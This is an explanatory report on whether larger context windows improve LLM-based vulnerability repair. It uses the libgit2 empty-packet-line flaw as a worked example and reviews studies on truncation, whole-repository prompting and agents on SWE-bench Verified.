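# Context window size and reasoning across functions and files in vulnerability repair

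## The claim and the dependencies a repair must respect

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. Vulnerability repair is the branch that deals with security flaws, which are faults an attacker can exploit. A repair system starts with flawed code, often accompanied by a description of the flaw or an input that triggers it, and must produce a patch that removes the flaw without breaking the rest of the program. Since 2022, researchers have built many of these systems around large language models. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) covers 63 of them, published between January 2022 and June 2025.

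A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in and produce in one session. A window of a million tokens can hold about four million characters, or 100,000 lines of code at forty characters a line. This is a rough estimate, because code splits into tokens differently from English prose and model families split text differently.

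### The claim in its strongest form

Model developers and the trade press often present a larger window as a better way to work. Google Cloud's *Long context* guide advises users to start by putting all their tokens into the window, where they might once have filtered or trimmed the text. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* described the model's 400,000-token window as relieving users of the need to split a large codebase across several calls.

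The argument for large context windows in vulnerability repair is that a correct fix often depends on facts outside the flawed function, such as who calls it and with what values, what those callers do with the result, and which definition in another file sets the size of a buffer. A small window can't hold all of that, so someone first has to truncate files, select pieces or summarise them, guessing which lines matter before anyone has understood the flaw. If the guess is wrong, the remaining code may not show it, and the model patches a function that looks complete. On this argument, a large window leads to a better patch because it holds the whole program, including the line the fix depends on.

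The claim is partly right. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) names several kinds of flaw that can be fully understood only by reading across functions. One is use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released; the release may be in one function and the later use in another. Another is an injection flaw in which the dangerous text arrives as an argument from a caller. Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Huang and others in which code models such as CodeBERT and CodeT5 often failed to produce correct patches because of limits on input and output length. Those models are small and old, though, so their failures don't show how much a further increase helps once a window is already large.

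The argument requires that the needed code fit in the window, that the model use that code, and that the patch improve as a result. Each of these steps can fail without the others failing.

Whether the code fits depends mostly on the size of the program, or of its relevant part, relative to the context window. It is harder to establish whether the model uses that code. Models often lose accuracy as their inputs get longer, so the usable context, the length up to which a model still works reliably, can be much shorter than the advertised window. Even if the model uses the code, the patch may not improve. The model might find the relevant caller, describe the flaw correctly and still write a bad patch, or it might have written the same good patch without seeing the caller.

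### A flaw spread over two files

CVE-2016-10129 is a small, well-documented example of what "the needed code" consists of. It is a flaw in libgit2, a C library that implements the core functions of the version-control system Git. According to *CVE-2016-10129 Detail*, its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw affected libgit2 before 0.24.6 and the 0.25 series before 0.25.1, and let a remote attacker cause a denial of service with an empty packet line. Lira and colleagues use it to motivate an experiment on detecting vulnerabilities.

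Git programs exchange data in packet lines. Each begins with four hexadecimal digits giving the length of the line, including the digits themselves, so "0004" is a line with no data. In libgit2, the function `git_pkt_parse_line` in `smart_pkt.c` reads one such line. It returns zero on success and a negative number on error. It also gives its caller the packet it has built, through a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address). A null pointer holds no usable address, and a C program that tries to read through one will normally crash.

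The maintainers' fix, in libgit2's *smart_pkt* file, shows how the function used to treat an empty line:

```
if (len == PKT_LEN_SIZE) {
    *out = line;
    return 0;
}
```

The branch moved the reading position forward and returned zero. It built no packet. Now take `recv_pkt`, a function in the other file, `smart_protocol.c`. It sets its packet pointer to null, calls the parser, leaves its loop if the return value is zero, and soon afterwards reads the packet's type:

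```
pkt_type = pkt->type;
```

With an empty line, `pkt` is still null at that point. (Lira and colleagues print a simplified version in which the parser itself sets the pointer to null. The actual branch wrote nothing to it. The null came from the caller's file and the misleading success from the parser's, which ties the two files together even more closely than the simplified version suggests.)

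Control flow is the order in which a program's statements can run, including branches, loops and early returns. In this case, an early return skips the later statements that would have built a packet. Data flow is the path a value takes from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. The null value starts in `recv_pkt`, passes through the parser unchanged, and comes back to the line that reads it. Here `recv_pkt` is the caller and the parser is the callee. A control or data link between two functions, in one file or in several, is an inter-procedural dependency.

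A call graph shows which functions call which others. In libgit2's `smart_protocol.c`, at least four functions call the parser directly: `git_smart__store_refs`, `recv_pkt`, `add_push_report_sideband_pkt` and `parse_report`. Several more reach it through `recv_pkt`, including the functions that negotiate a fetch and download the data. A call graph would give a repair system this list of functions to check, but it would not show how any of them handles a missing packet.

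A slice selects statements instead of functions. It keeps only those that affect a chosen statement, or those that the chosen statement affects. For example, a backward slice from the line that reads the packet's type keeps the line that sets the pointer to null, the call to the parser and the test on the return value. If the slicing tool follows calls into other files, it also keeps the early return for empty lines, so the slice contains the whole flaw in a handful of statements. If the tool stops at the edge of the function, the slice omits the early return and the call looks harmless. "A simplified piece of the program" can therefore preserve the flaw or hide it, depending on how it was made, and the case against small windows is about pieces that hide it.

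### Where the fault lies, and where to fix it

A reader who sees only the parser cannot tell whether anything is wrong. The parser never dereferences a null pointer, and returning success without a packet could be a sensible convention for telling callers to skip an empty line, provided that every caller knows about it. A comment in the old code shows that the programmers had not decided how to handle empty lines or whether to try again with the next one.

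The caller is no more conclusive, because reading a packet after the parser returns success is correct if success guarantees a packet. Local style doesn't settle the convention either. Another function in the same file, `git_smart__detect_caps`, does check for a null packet, and a comment there calls a missing packet odd but not a problem. The flaw is a mismatch between the parser and the caller over what zero means, so a reader needs both functions to see it.

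The same ambiguity applies to the repair. A fix in the callers would add a null check after each call, and the flaw would remain on any path it missed. Each check would also need a decision about whether to skip the line or stop with an error. `git_smart__store_refs`, `recv_pkt` and `parse_report` all set their pointer to null at the start and later read through it without checking it. `add_push_report_sideband_pkt` passes its packet to another function, which reads it.

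The maintainers edited the callee, libgit2's parser, which now records the message "Invalid empty packet" and returns an error for an empty line. This small change covers every caller because the callers already stop on an ordinary error code. But someone repairing the parser still needs to know how its callers handle errors, because they treat one code, `GIT_EBUFS`, as a sign that the rest of the line has yet to arrive. libgit2's `recv_pkt`, for instance, responds to it by fetching more data and trying again. A patch that returned `GIT_EBUFS` for an empty line would compile and remove the null read, but the program would then treat a complete line as unfinished.

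The maintainers said they chose to return an error because the Git protocol does not specify what an empty packet line means, and neither function contains that fact. A comment above libgit2's parser reproduces the grammar of packet lines, but the grammar covers only their form, not how a program should respond to an empty one. A repair can therefore depend on more than code, and even a context window that held the entire repository would not necessarily include the protocol's documentation.

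The two files together are about 1,600 lines, on the order of ten thousand tokens by Google's rule of thumb. This textbook cross-file vulnerability would fit many times over into context windows that are now several generations old. Code can be far apart in a program without adding up to much text. If a model with a modest window fails on this flaw, it is probably because nobody supplied the second file, or because the model had both files and didn't make the connection. A large window would help with the first problem, since nobody would need to know in advance which file matters, but that advantage is narrower than the claim suggests.

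### Four things that change together

Current context windows are very large. The figures below for Claude models come from Anthropic's *Models overview* and those for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, both as of autumn 2026. The Gemini figure is less certain because it comes from AI Toolbox, a third-party site.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Maximum output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
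| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1 million | 128,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older, for comparison) | 200,000 | 32,000 |

Only part of a context window is available for code. OpenAI caps the input to GPT-6 Astra at 922,000 tokens and leaves the remaining 128,000 for the model's output. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, the company doubles the input price for the whole request, from $10 to $20 per million tokens. A single prompt at the maximum therefore costs about $18 before any output, unless part of the text is already cached.

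The context window limits how much text a model can process at once, and it is easy to confuse with three other things that affect a repair. The first is supplied context, the code and text the model is given, which may fill very little of the window. The two libgit2 files would take up about one per cent of any current window. The second is the model's strength, meaning its skill at reasoning about code regardless of how much it is given. The third is the set of tools it can use. OpenAI lists a hosted shell, file search and a patch-applying tool among those available to GPT-6 Astra. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools for searching, editing and running code. The prompts, tools and control software around a model are its harness.

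Tools can do part of the job attributed to the context window. An agent that has read the libgit2 parser can search the repository for the parser's name and open its callers one by one, without loading everything else. Yang and colleagues, comparing families of repair systems, say that agents can handle bugs that cross files, though with more delay and complexity, and that plain prompting is limited by the context window. A larger window still helps an agent by giving it room for search results and earlier attempts, but an agent's success on a cross-file flaw is not evidence that the model needed to see the whole program at once.

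Newer models tend to differ from older ones in several ways at once. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a context window five times as large as Opus 4.1's and a maximum output four times as large. It also comes from later training, and people are likely to run it in newer harnesses and give it more code. If Opus 5.5 repairs more vulnerabilities, as one would certainly expect, this comparison can't show how much the larger window contributed, if it contributed at all.

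Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both have a context window of one million tokens, so advertised window size can't explain any difference between them on a repair task. Anthropic recommends Haiku for tasks such as classification and extraction, and Fable for demanding reasoning. Haiku's input price starts at $0.10 per million tokens, compared with $8 for Fable.

Better experiments use one model and change one variable. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) gave a single model the same bugs repeatedly with different amounts of surrounding code. This isolates the effect of supplied context, which is close to the claim, but it doesn't vary the window size. Testing the window itself would require capping the same model at different lengths, keeping the tools fixed, and using some method to select or summarize context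 when it doesn't all fit.

### How researchers score a repair

Most repair experiments judge a patch by running the patched program. Sepidband and colleagues describe the aim of program repair as making a faulty program meet its specification, which in practice usually means passing a test suite. The resolve rate is the share of tasks where the model's patch passes all the tests. For vulnerabilities, researchers can add a proof of concept, an input known to trigger the flaw. The patched program should handle this input safely, and the ordinary tests check that nothing else has broken.

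Both checks can only catch flaws in the code they exercise. A patch for libgit2 that added a null check only to `recv_pkt` would pass a proof of concept that reaches the flaw through `recv_pkt`, but `parse_report` would remain unchanged. Coverage therefore matters to the question of context, because a narrow check can accept a patch written without knowledge of the other callers. Yang and colleagues list verifying a patch beyond a limited test suite among the field's unsolved problems.

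Some studies compare the text of a patch with that of the developers' own. VulMaster, Yang and colleagues' vulnerability repair system, raised the share of exact matches from 10.2% to 20.0% on a collection of 5,800 vulnerable C and C++ functions. Unlike a thin test suite, which can accept bad patches, exact match can reject good ones. It would count every caller-side fix for libgit2 as wrong, however safe, because the maintainers happened to edit the callee.

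In detection experiments, the model only classifies code as vulnerable or not, and doesn't produce a patch. A model that labels everything vulnerable will catch every flaw. Paired accuracy guards against this by measuring the share of cases in which the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. Success on a pair suggests that the model detected what the fix changed, which is useful for repair, but the model would still have to write the fix.

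Much of the evidence on repair comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real tasks from 12 Python repositories, including Django, Matplotlib, scikit-learn and SymPy. Sepidband and colleagues write that each task includes a GitHub issue that reports a bug or requests a feature, the repository before the fix, the developers' patch, and the tests used to judge whether a new patch is correct. Some fixes change a single line and others span several files, so the benchmark does test the cross-file reasoning in the claim.

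Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. A patch for a GitHub issue usually has to correct behaviour that some user has run into, whereas a security patch has to hold up against someone looking for another way in. The tasks are also in Python. Lira and colleagues point out that Python manages memory automatically, which protects it from much of the low-level corruption found in C and C++ but leaves it more exposed to injection flaws and logic errors. A result on SWE-bench Verified is therefore decent evidence about whether more context helps a model repair code that spans several files, but weaker evidence about a memory-safety flaw in a C library, where the patch has to protect every path that reaches the faulty code.

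## Experiments with small context windows

The case for large windows grew out of the limits of language models in 2021, which could not read most source files whole. Anyone using one to repair code had to decide what to leave out. Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, tested seven code-completion models, including three versions of OpenAI's Codex. The models had context windows of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, which had to hold both the prompt and the model's answer. "Zero-shot" means that nobody had trained these models to repair code. They received a program that stopped where the fix should go, and they continued it.

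### Cutting real programs to fit

The short programs written for the experiment fit into every model's context window, and each received a working repair from at least one model. Pearce and colleagues then tested the models on 12 real flaws in three C libraries that handle images and XML documents. The files containing these flaws ranged from 162 to about 15,700 lines. At forty characters a line, the longest would be roughly 157,000 tokens, almost forty times the largest context window in the study.

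The researchers shortened each file in the same way. The prompt began with the file's `#define` lines, which in C give names to constants such as buffer sizes, followed by the flawed function from its start up to the flawed line. Most versions of the prompt then added a comment naming the bug, and some repeated the faulty code inside the comment. If the result was still too long, the software deleted lines from the top until the prompt and the expected answer fit in the context window.

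This recipe produced a crude version of the "simplified piece of the program" that advocates of large windows object to. A slice would have followed values and calls, but the recipe mostly took the code above the flaw. The model received no code from other files and almost none from after the flawed line. When space ran short, the constants were removed first.

The recipe sometimes kept the context needed for a repair. In one libtiff flaw, a loop could run past the end of an array. The Codex model code-davinci-001 added a condition that kept the loop counter below `MAX_SAMPLES`, the kind of named constant that the `#define` lines supply. Pearce and colleagues judged the patch equivalent to the developers' own.

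Pearce and colleagues counted a flaw as repaired if the patched program compiled, passed the library's tests and no longer crashed on the input that had triggered the flaw. By that standard, the models together repaired 8 of the 12 flaws, while ExtractFix, an earlier tool that does not use a language model, repaired 10. Only 982 of the models' 19,600 attempts passed. The researchers read each model's highest-confidence passing patches and judged 24 of the 38 unreasonable, including all those they read for two of the eight repaired flaws. The other six flaws each had at least one patch they considered reasonable.

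Window size doesn't explain the individual failures very well. The 162-line file is about 1,600 tokens long and would have fitted in a 4,096-token window, yet no model fixed its flaw in any attempt. Code-davinci-001 wrote a patch identical to the developers' for a flaw in a 15,400-line file, even though its window could hold less than 3% of that file. Pearce and colleagues did find that models performed worse when a fix needed complex context. They also pointed to fixes that required a lot of new code, and to one small fix with awkward logic in nested loops.

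The design also made the task easier. Pearce and colleagues chose only flaws that developers had fixed within a single file, because the models generally could not take in several. They also used the developers' patches to tell each model where to write its fix. The experiment therefore tests repair in a small window only when the fix fits in one file and its location is already known.

### When "less context" meant fewer hints

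In the same work, Pearce and colleagues gave the models two flawed hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and reported that the models seemed to do better with less context. For one of the designs, the Codex model code-cushman-001 produced 231 correct versions out of 242 valid ones when the prompt contained no hints, but only 2 out of 245 when the prompt included the faulty code and an error message.

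The designs were 14 and 17 lines long, so both kinds of prompt fitted easily and the window size played no part. "Context" here meant the hints in a comment. Pearce and colleagues suggest that models tended to write correct versions of such simple circuits without hints because correct versions were more probable than faulty ones. This did not always hold. On one of the designs, code-davinci-002 got 225 out of 247 right when the prompt included the faulty code, but without it produced only four valid designs, one of them correct.

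In seven short software examples, prompts with more information produced better results on average. With no hints, 40.2% of the programs that compiled were both safe and functional, compared with 52.5% when the prompt included the faulty code and the error message. In one example, a web page that greets the user, only the faulty code showed that the greeting needed paragraph tags. Without that code in the prompt, the model wrote a safe page that failed the functional tests. A repair system that trims faulty code from the prompt may therefore also remove information about what the program should do.

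### The whole function or only the faulty line

In *Pre-trained Model-based Automated Software Vulnerability Repair*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested how much the rest of a function helps models repair a vulnerable line. They trained five small code models on vulnerable C and C++ functions and their fixes, once with the whole function as input and once with only the vulnerable line. The models could read at most 512 tokens. Each could generate 50 candidate patches, and a repair counted as successful if one of them exactly matched the developers' patch.

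Four of the five models did better with only the vulnerable line. CodeBERT rose from 32.94% to 48.65%, GraphCodeBERT from 37.98% to 52.29% and UniXcoder from 40.62% to 48.30%. CodeGPT also gained. Only CodeT5 lost, falling from 44.96% to 40.45%. (Zhang and colleagues give the average gain as 8.30 percentage points in one place and 4.07 in another. Only the first figure fits the range they report for the individual models.)

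Their explanation is that models such as CodeBERT, which had no C code in their original training, had difficulty connecting distant parts of a function. Truncation may be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Their averages imply that a little under half of the test functions were longer than 500 tokens. If the flawed line came after the cut-off, a model given the "whole" function never received it, while a model given only the line always did. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of extra code and truncation, so it can't show that surrounding code is useless.

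On average, the models matched the developers' patch for 46.21% of functions under 500 tokens and 30.52% of longer ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to truncation. But most of the decline occurred among functions short enough that the limit should have cut little or nothing, with accuracy falling from 57.36% for those under 100 tokens to 38.52% for those between 400 and 500. Longer functions are probably also harder to repair for reasons that a larger window would not remove.

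In *Out of Context*, Prenner and Robbes (2023) trained versions of CodeT5 with a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens and varied only the number of lines around the bug, from 1 to 28 on each side. Even at the largest setting, only 2.2% of the examples had to be truncated to fit. The bugs came from Java and Python projects and were not specifically vulnerabilities. A repair again counted as successful only if it was an exact match, here among five candidates.

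More lines raised the share of repaired bugs on all three of their datasets, from 20.4% to 26.3% on MegaDiff, from 29.7% to 38.6% on ManySStuBs4J and from 53% to 62% on TSSB-3M. The two studies overlap on CodeT5, and there the results agree, since CodeT5 was the only model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison that did better with the whole function.

The gains were largest for bugs whose fix needs a particular name, such as a different variable or function. With only one line of context on each side, that name is often missing, and the model would have to guess it. The gains were very small for wrong operators and wrong true-or-false values, presumably because a model can correct those without more context.

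Results for individual bugs were much less consistent than the averages. Of the bugs that the model could fix at some context size, about 9% became fixable at a certain size and stayed fixable at larger ones, while about 1% became permanently unfixable as the context grew. Another 35% switched between fixable and unfixable with no clear pattern. Prenner and Robbes trained a separate model for each size, so some of this inconsistency may come from variation between training runs. It is still a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from a single example that a model fixed at one context size but not at another.

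### Raising the limit itself

Two studies from 2025 varied the input limit, though neither asked the models to write a patch. In *Data and Context Matter*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) trained UniXcoder to classify single C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe, first with a limit of 512 tokens and then with 1,024. They measured the result with an F1 score, which equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and R is recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags). A model needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

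Doubling the limit raised UniXcoder's F1 score from 84.68% to 94.23%. A variant with extra training on C, C++ and C# went from 88.8% to 94.73%. For the basic model, precision rose by 13 points and recall by six. Both gains make sense if truncation sometimes removes the flaw, causing a miss, and sometimes removes the check that makes the code safe, causing a false alarm.

This is the clearest evidence for a larger window among these studies, because the model and the data stayed the same. But in the same comparison, CodeBERT scored 91% with 512 tokens, better than either UniXcoder variant at that limit. The gap between models at the same limit was as large as the gain from doubling the limit. CodeLlama, with about seven billion parameters and a 1,024-token limit, scored 79.73%, but Safdar and colleagues adjusted only a small part of the model in training, so this was not a fair comparison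 of designs.

The test data is also unreliable. Safdar and colleagues ran this test on BigVul, a widely used collection of vulnerable functions. Their own review of datasets cites a manual inspection that found only about 25% of BigVul's labels correct, as well as a duplication rate above 12.7%. A model can score well on such data by learning any features that correlate with the labels, whether or not they relate to vulnerability. Separate scores for functions above and below 512 tokens would show whether the gain came from restored code, but Safdar and colleagues report only one score for all functions.

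*From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied a different task, deciding whether a change to a program is a security patch. Developers sometimes fix a vulnerability without announcing it, and users who don't recognise the fix may delay installing it. Han and colleagues ran two open models, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3, with context windows of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They used three methods: a plain prompt containing only the code change, an augmented prompt that added information such as the developers' message, and an agent that could request such information as it worked.

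Larger windows did better in most cases, though the plain Llama-3.1 prompt was an exception. Han and colleagues chart the 4,096-token results and discuss the numbers for the smallest and largest windows. The false positive rate below is the share of ordinary changes that the model wrongly called security patches.

| Model and method | Window (tokens) | Accuracy | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
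| Llama-3.1, augmented prompt | 2,048 | 51.03% | 45.64% | 29.47% |
| Llama-3.1, augmented prompt | 8,192 | 53.00% | 49.40% | 22.28% |
| Gemma-3, agent | 2,048 | 40.65% | 35.68% | 16.64% |
| Gemma-3, agent | 8,192 | 43.30% | 39.18% | 14.22% |

These gains are modest for a fourfold increase in window size, and truncation was not the main cause of Llama-3.1's errors. With 8,192 tokens, it still answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 53% of the time, and its scores imply that it missed more than 60% of the security patches.

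Han and colleagues illustrate the effect with the patch for CVE-2016-2842, a flaw in the cryptographic library OpenSSL. The code changes and the developers' message totaled more than 16,000 characters, or over 4,000 tokens. A 2,048-token window cut off part of the code, and Llama-3.1 misclassified the patch as a routine performance update. With a 4,096-token window, it correctly identified the patch as a security patch.

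This example is a good illustration of what truncation can do, but it does not isolate the effect of losing code. The model was using the augmented prompt, which also gives the flaw's CVE number and weakness category after the code. If the software cut the end of the prompt, the smaller window removed those clues too, and a CVE number alone is a strong hint that a change fixes a vulnerability. The larger window may have restored the code the model needed or information close to the answer.

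### Shorter patches and lost control flow

Another argument for large windows is that a model that sees little of the code simplifies the program, dropping branches and checks it doesn't understand. In VulnLLMEval (2024), an evaluation of how well language models find and patch vulnerabilities, the models' patches were shorter than the developers'. This shows a difference in style, but it is poor evidence that the models dropped control flow.

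A patch's length does not determine whether it changes control flow. In another of the libtiff flaws that Pearce and colleagues studied, code-cushman-001 changed the condition `count >= 4` to `count >= 5`. This one-character patch changed when a branch runs, and the researchers judged it equivalent to the developers' fix.

Developers' patches also contain code that the repair doesn't strictly need. For example, when the libgit2 maintainers made the parser reject empty packet lines, they also recorded an error message. A model could write a shorter patch that returned the same error code without the message, and the program would follow the same path. A longer patch could be worse, such as one that added null checks across the parser's callers.

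A short patch isn't necessarily safe. A model can stop a crash by deleting the feature that crashes, and tests with poor coverage may still pass. That patch can have the same line count as a good one-character fix, so line count can't be used to tell them apart.

A model may write a short patch because the relevant branch was outside its context window, because it was told to make a minimal change, or because it reasons badly about code that is in full view. To show that the window size caused the missing code, researchers would have to give the same model the same flaw with different context limits. They would then map the possible paths through each patched program and look for branches, loops or early returns that the model removed but the developers kept. They would have to interpret missing branches carefully, because removing a branch is occasionally the right fix.

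No experiment described in this section measured the loss that way. Prenner and Robbes compared the text of patches, as did Zhang and colleagues. Pearce and colleagues ran tests and read some of the patches, and the two studies that changed the input limit produced no patches. Models with small windows may well lose control flow more often, but this is still a hypothesis.

### From a thousand tokens to a million

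Removing truncation helps at small window sizes, at least for detection, because a 512-token limit truncates many ordinary functions and a 2,048-token limit can truncate a large patch. Once the whole function or patch fits, enlarging the window further doesn't add to this benefit. The CVE-2016-2842 patch would take up less than 0.5% of a million-token window and would also fit easily into 100,000 tokens.

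A window of 100,000 tokens holds about 10,000 lines of code, and hardly any single function is that long. For most flaws, the function under repair already fits, so going to a million tokens makes room for other code, such as the rest of a very large file or many other files. The small-window experiments can't be extrapolated to this increase, because they mostly measured the harm from truncating the code that the model had to judge or repair.

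These experiments give some reason to think that distant code could matter. Prenner and Robbes found that, even with 200 lines of surrounding code, about a quarter of the names used in the correct fixes were missing. Those names must come from further away. A larger window could include the code that defines them, but that helps only if the model can pick them out. Prenner and Robbes also found diminishing returns beyond about 50 lines, and most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse with a whole function than with one line.

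These results are hard to compare with what current models would do, because most of the experiments used older models that are tiny by current standards and were often trained for one task. A current model may handle irrelevant code far better and so avoid the losses that Zhang and colleagues saw. It may also need less surrounding code, because it can infer more from a fragment.

The three repair studies all told the model where the flaw was, so they could not have detected one possible advantage of a large window. When the flaw's location is unknown, nobody can choose the right 50 lines to give the model, and loading far more of the program might be worthwhile even if most of it is irrelevant. Testing this requires an experiment in which the model receives close to a whole repository and has to find the relevant code itself.

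## Whole repositories in one prompt

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, gave Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro a GitHub issue and as much of the repository as fit in its two-million-token window, then asked for a patch in one reply. The model could not search, open files or run code. This setup resolved 38.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.0% for the better of two established repair systems using the same model.

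Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. They took 100 tasks from the same benchmark and built 64,000-token prompts that included every file the developers had changed. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model, resolved 7% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano resolved none.

The prompts in the failed experiment were far shorter than those in the successful one, so length alone can't explain the difference in results. The two teams also used different models, asked for patches in different formats, and handled the models' replies differently.

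### How the repositories fitted

Only 21.2% of the benchmark's tasks had a repository that fit whole within two million tokens. Jiang and colleagues removed test files, files in other languages, comments and docstrings (descriptions written inside Python functions), which raised the share to 85.0%. For the remaining tasks, Gemini received the issue and the names of the folders and files, and ranked them by likely relevance. Software then added files in that order until the prompt was full. The prompt included the files that needed changing 98.8% of the time.

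For about one task in seven, the prompt left out part of the repository, and the model had to guess which files to drop before reading any of them. A large context window should make that guess unnecessary, but it was an easy one because the model only had to discard obviously irrelevant files.

On a random sample of 100 of the benchmark's tasks, Gemini-1.5-Pro resolved 32% with comments and docstrings removed and 27% with them included. The extra length seems to have hurt performance more than the comments helped, although comments did hold some of the evidence in the libgit2 flaw.

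The instructions mattered far more than the comments. Jiang and colleagues prompted the model to locate the fault, copy out the relevant code, reason about the repair and then write the patch. When they removed the step-by-step reasoning, the resolve rate on those 100 tasks fell from 32% to 9% with the same model and context window.

The full benchmark score of 38.0% also includes some help from running code. For each task, the model wrote eight candidate patches. The software then ran tests on them, some that reproduced the reported bug and some that checked existing behaviour, and chose the most common patch remaining after the tests. The 32% above is the score without this selection.

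### A better model or a bigger window

Agentless, the system that scored 32.0%, is a fixed pipeline that finds the relevant files, writes patches and tests them. Jiang and colleagues had to rework it for Gemini because the original version scored only 11.0% with that model. The reworked version used the same selection from eight candidate patches, so the six-point lead over it is a reasonable comparison. CodeAct, a full agent from the open-source project OpenHands, scored 18.8% with Gemini-1.5-Pro, apparently without selecting from eight patches.

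Gemini-1.5-Pro handled long inputs well but was worse at coding than the best models with smaller context windows. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried a two-stage version. Gemini read the trimmed repository and listed the most relevant files, then Claude-3.7-Sonnet wrote the patch from only the top six.

| Method | Gemini-1.5-Pro | Claude-3.7-Sonnet | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository in one prompt | 38.0% | – | 50.8% |
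| Gemini-1.5-Pro picks six files, this model repairs | 39.2% | 48.6% | – |
| Agentless, adapted where necessary | 32.0% | 45.2% | 47.8% |
| CodeAct | 18.8% | 58.0% | 46.4% |

The second row is the most informative because it changes only the model that wrote the patch, which added 9.4 points. Gemini-1.5-Pro chose the files in both cases, and the model writing the patch saw six of them. Claude-3.7-Sonnet did better still, at 58.0%, when it worked as an agent and looked for the code itself, though that figure comes from OpenHands, not from a run by Jiang and colleagues.

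A large context window made the single-prompt method possible but didn't determine how well it worked. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the newest model tested, had a window of one million tokens, half the size of its predecessor's, but scored almost 13 points higher. Two other models with million-token windows did much worse. On the 100-task sample, without test-based selection, the method resolved 51% of tasks with Gemini-2.5-Pro, 24% with Gemini-Flash-2.0 and 15% with Minimax-Text-001.

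The large window did help the model find the files. When Gemini-1.5-Pro read the trimmed repository and named six files, it made 75 localization errors over the 500 tasks, compared with 88 for Agentless's combination of prompting and similarity search. This advantage is fairly small, and the small-window repair experiments could not have detected it.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a test whose results count against their own approach. They put the files that needed changing at the front of the prompt and added increasing amounts of the repository after them. As the prompt grew from 100,000 tokens to a million, the share of tasks solved fell from 39% to 31%. With eight attempts per task, the share with at least one success fell from 53% to 47%. In million-token prompts, the share solved was 26% with the key files at the end and 32% with them at the front.

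Nobody could use the best of these settings in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which files are the right ones. Still, once the model had those files, the extra 900,000 tokens of code did not help it write the patch. On this evidence, a large window is useful for finding the right files, but searching this way reduces accuracy.

It also costs more, averaging $2.60 per task against $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. The researchers estimate that reusing the processed repository for later questions would cut that to about $0.73, although each task in this benchmark starts from a slightly different version of the code.

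How far this applies to other programs depends on their size. Jiang and colleagues point out that fewer than 2% of GitHub repositories have over 100,000 lines of code, so the benchmark's repositories, which averaged about 1.4 million tokens even without comments, are unusually large. Most projects would fit into a current million-token window with little or no trimming.

### Every needed file in the prompt

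Raju and colleagues made sure that each prompt included every file in the developers' patch, so that a model could not fail because the search had missed one. They ranked pieces of the repository with BM25, a standard formula for matching keywords, and then added any of these files that the ranking had missed.

Raju and colleagues contrast the result with GPT-5-nano's performance as an agent. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that lets a model work through a command line, it resolved 31% of 100 tasks, compared with 0% from a single prompt. The agent's runs were also short, so they conclude that agents succeed by breaking a task into small steps, and that models can't yet reason reliably over long code inputs.

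GPT-5-nano's score of zero doesn't show that the long prompts caused the failures, because the experiment had no short-prompt control. Such a control would give the model the same 100 tasks with, for example, only the files that needed changing, and ask for a patch in the same format. If the model scored zero there too, prompt length would not explain the result.

The models were also small. GPT-5-nano is a budget model, and Raju and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run their larger open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-32B, at 64,000 tokens. They tested those two only as agents, and the models resolved 30.3% and 15.2%. They tested Qwen3-Coder only with the single prompt. Only GPT-5-nano has a score in both settings, so the comparison between agents and long prompts depends on that model alone.

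The two settings differ in much more than length. An agent can run the program, see that its edit failed and try again, whereas the single prompt allowed one attempt with no feedback. One might therefore expect a 31-point gap even if GPT-5-nano could read 64,000 tokens perfectly.

Guaranteeing that the prompt contains the right files also helps less than it may appear to. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) ran three open models as agents on all 500 tasks, with and without a list of the files that the developers had changed. The list raised the combined resolve rate from 44.7% to 52.4%. Almost half of the tasks still failed even when the agent knew which files to change and could run code. Much of the difficulty lies in writing the right change, which putting a file into the prompt does not solve.

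### Patches that could not be applied

Raju and colleagues read the failed outputs and found two common faults. Some patches named files that did not exist in the repository, and others had wrong line numbers.

The line numbers come from the unified diff, the usual format for exchanging changes to code, which Raju's models had to write. Each block of changes in a diff begins with a header such as `@@ -159,26 +159,37 @@`. This one, from GPT-5-nano's attempt at a task in Matplotlib, describes 26 lines of the old file and 37 lines of the new file, both starting at line 159. The lines that follow have to match those counts, but this patch was much shorter than its header implied. A tool that enforces the format rejects such a patch, even if the change would have fixed the bug.

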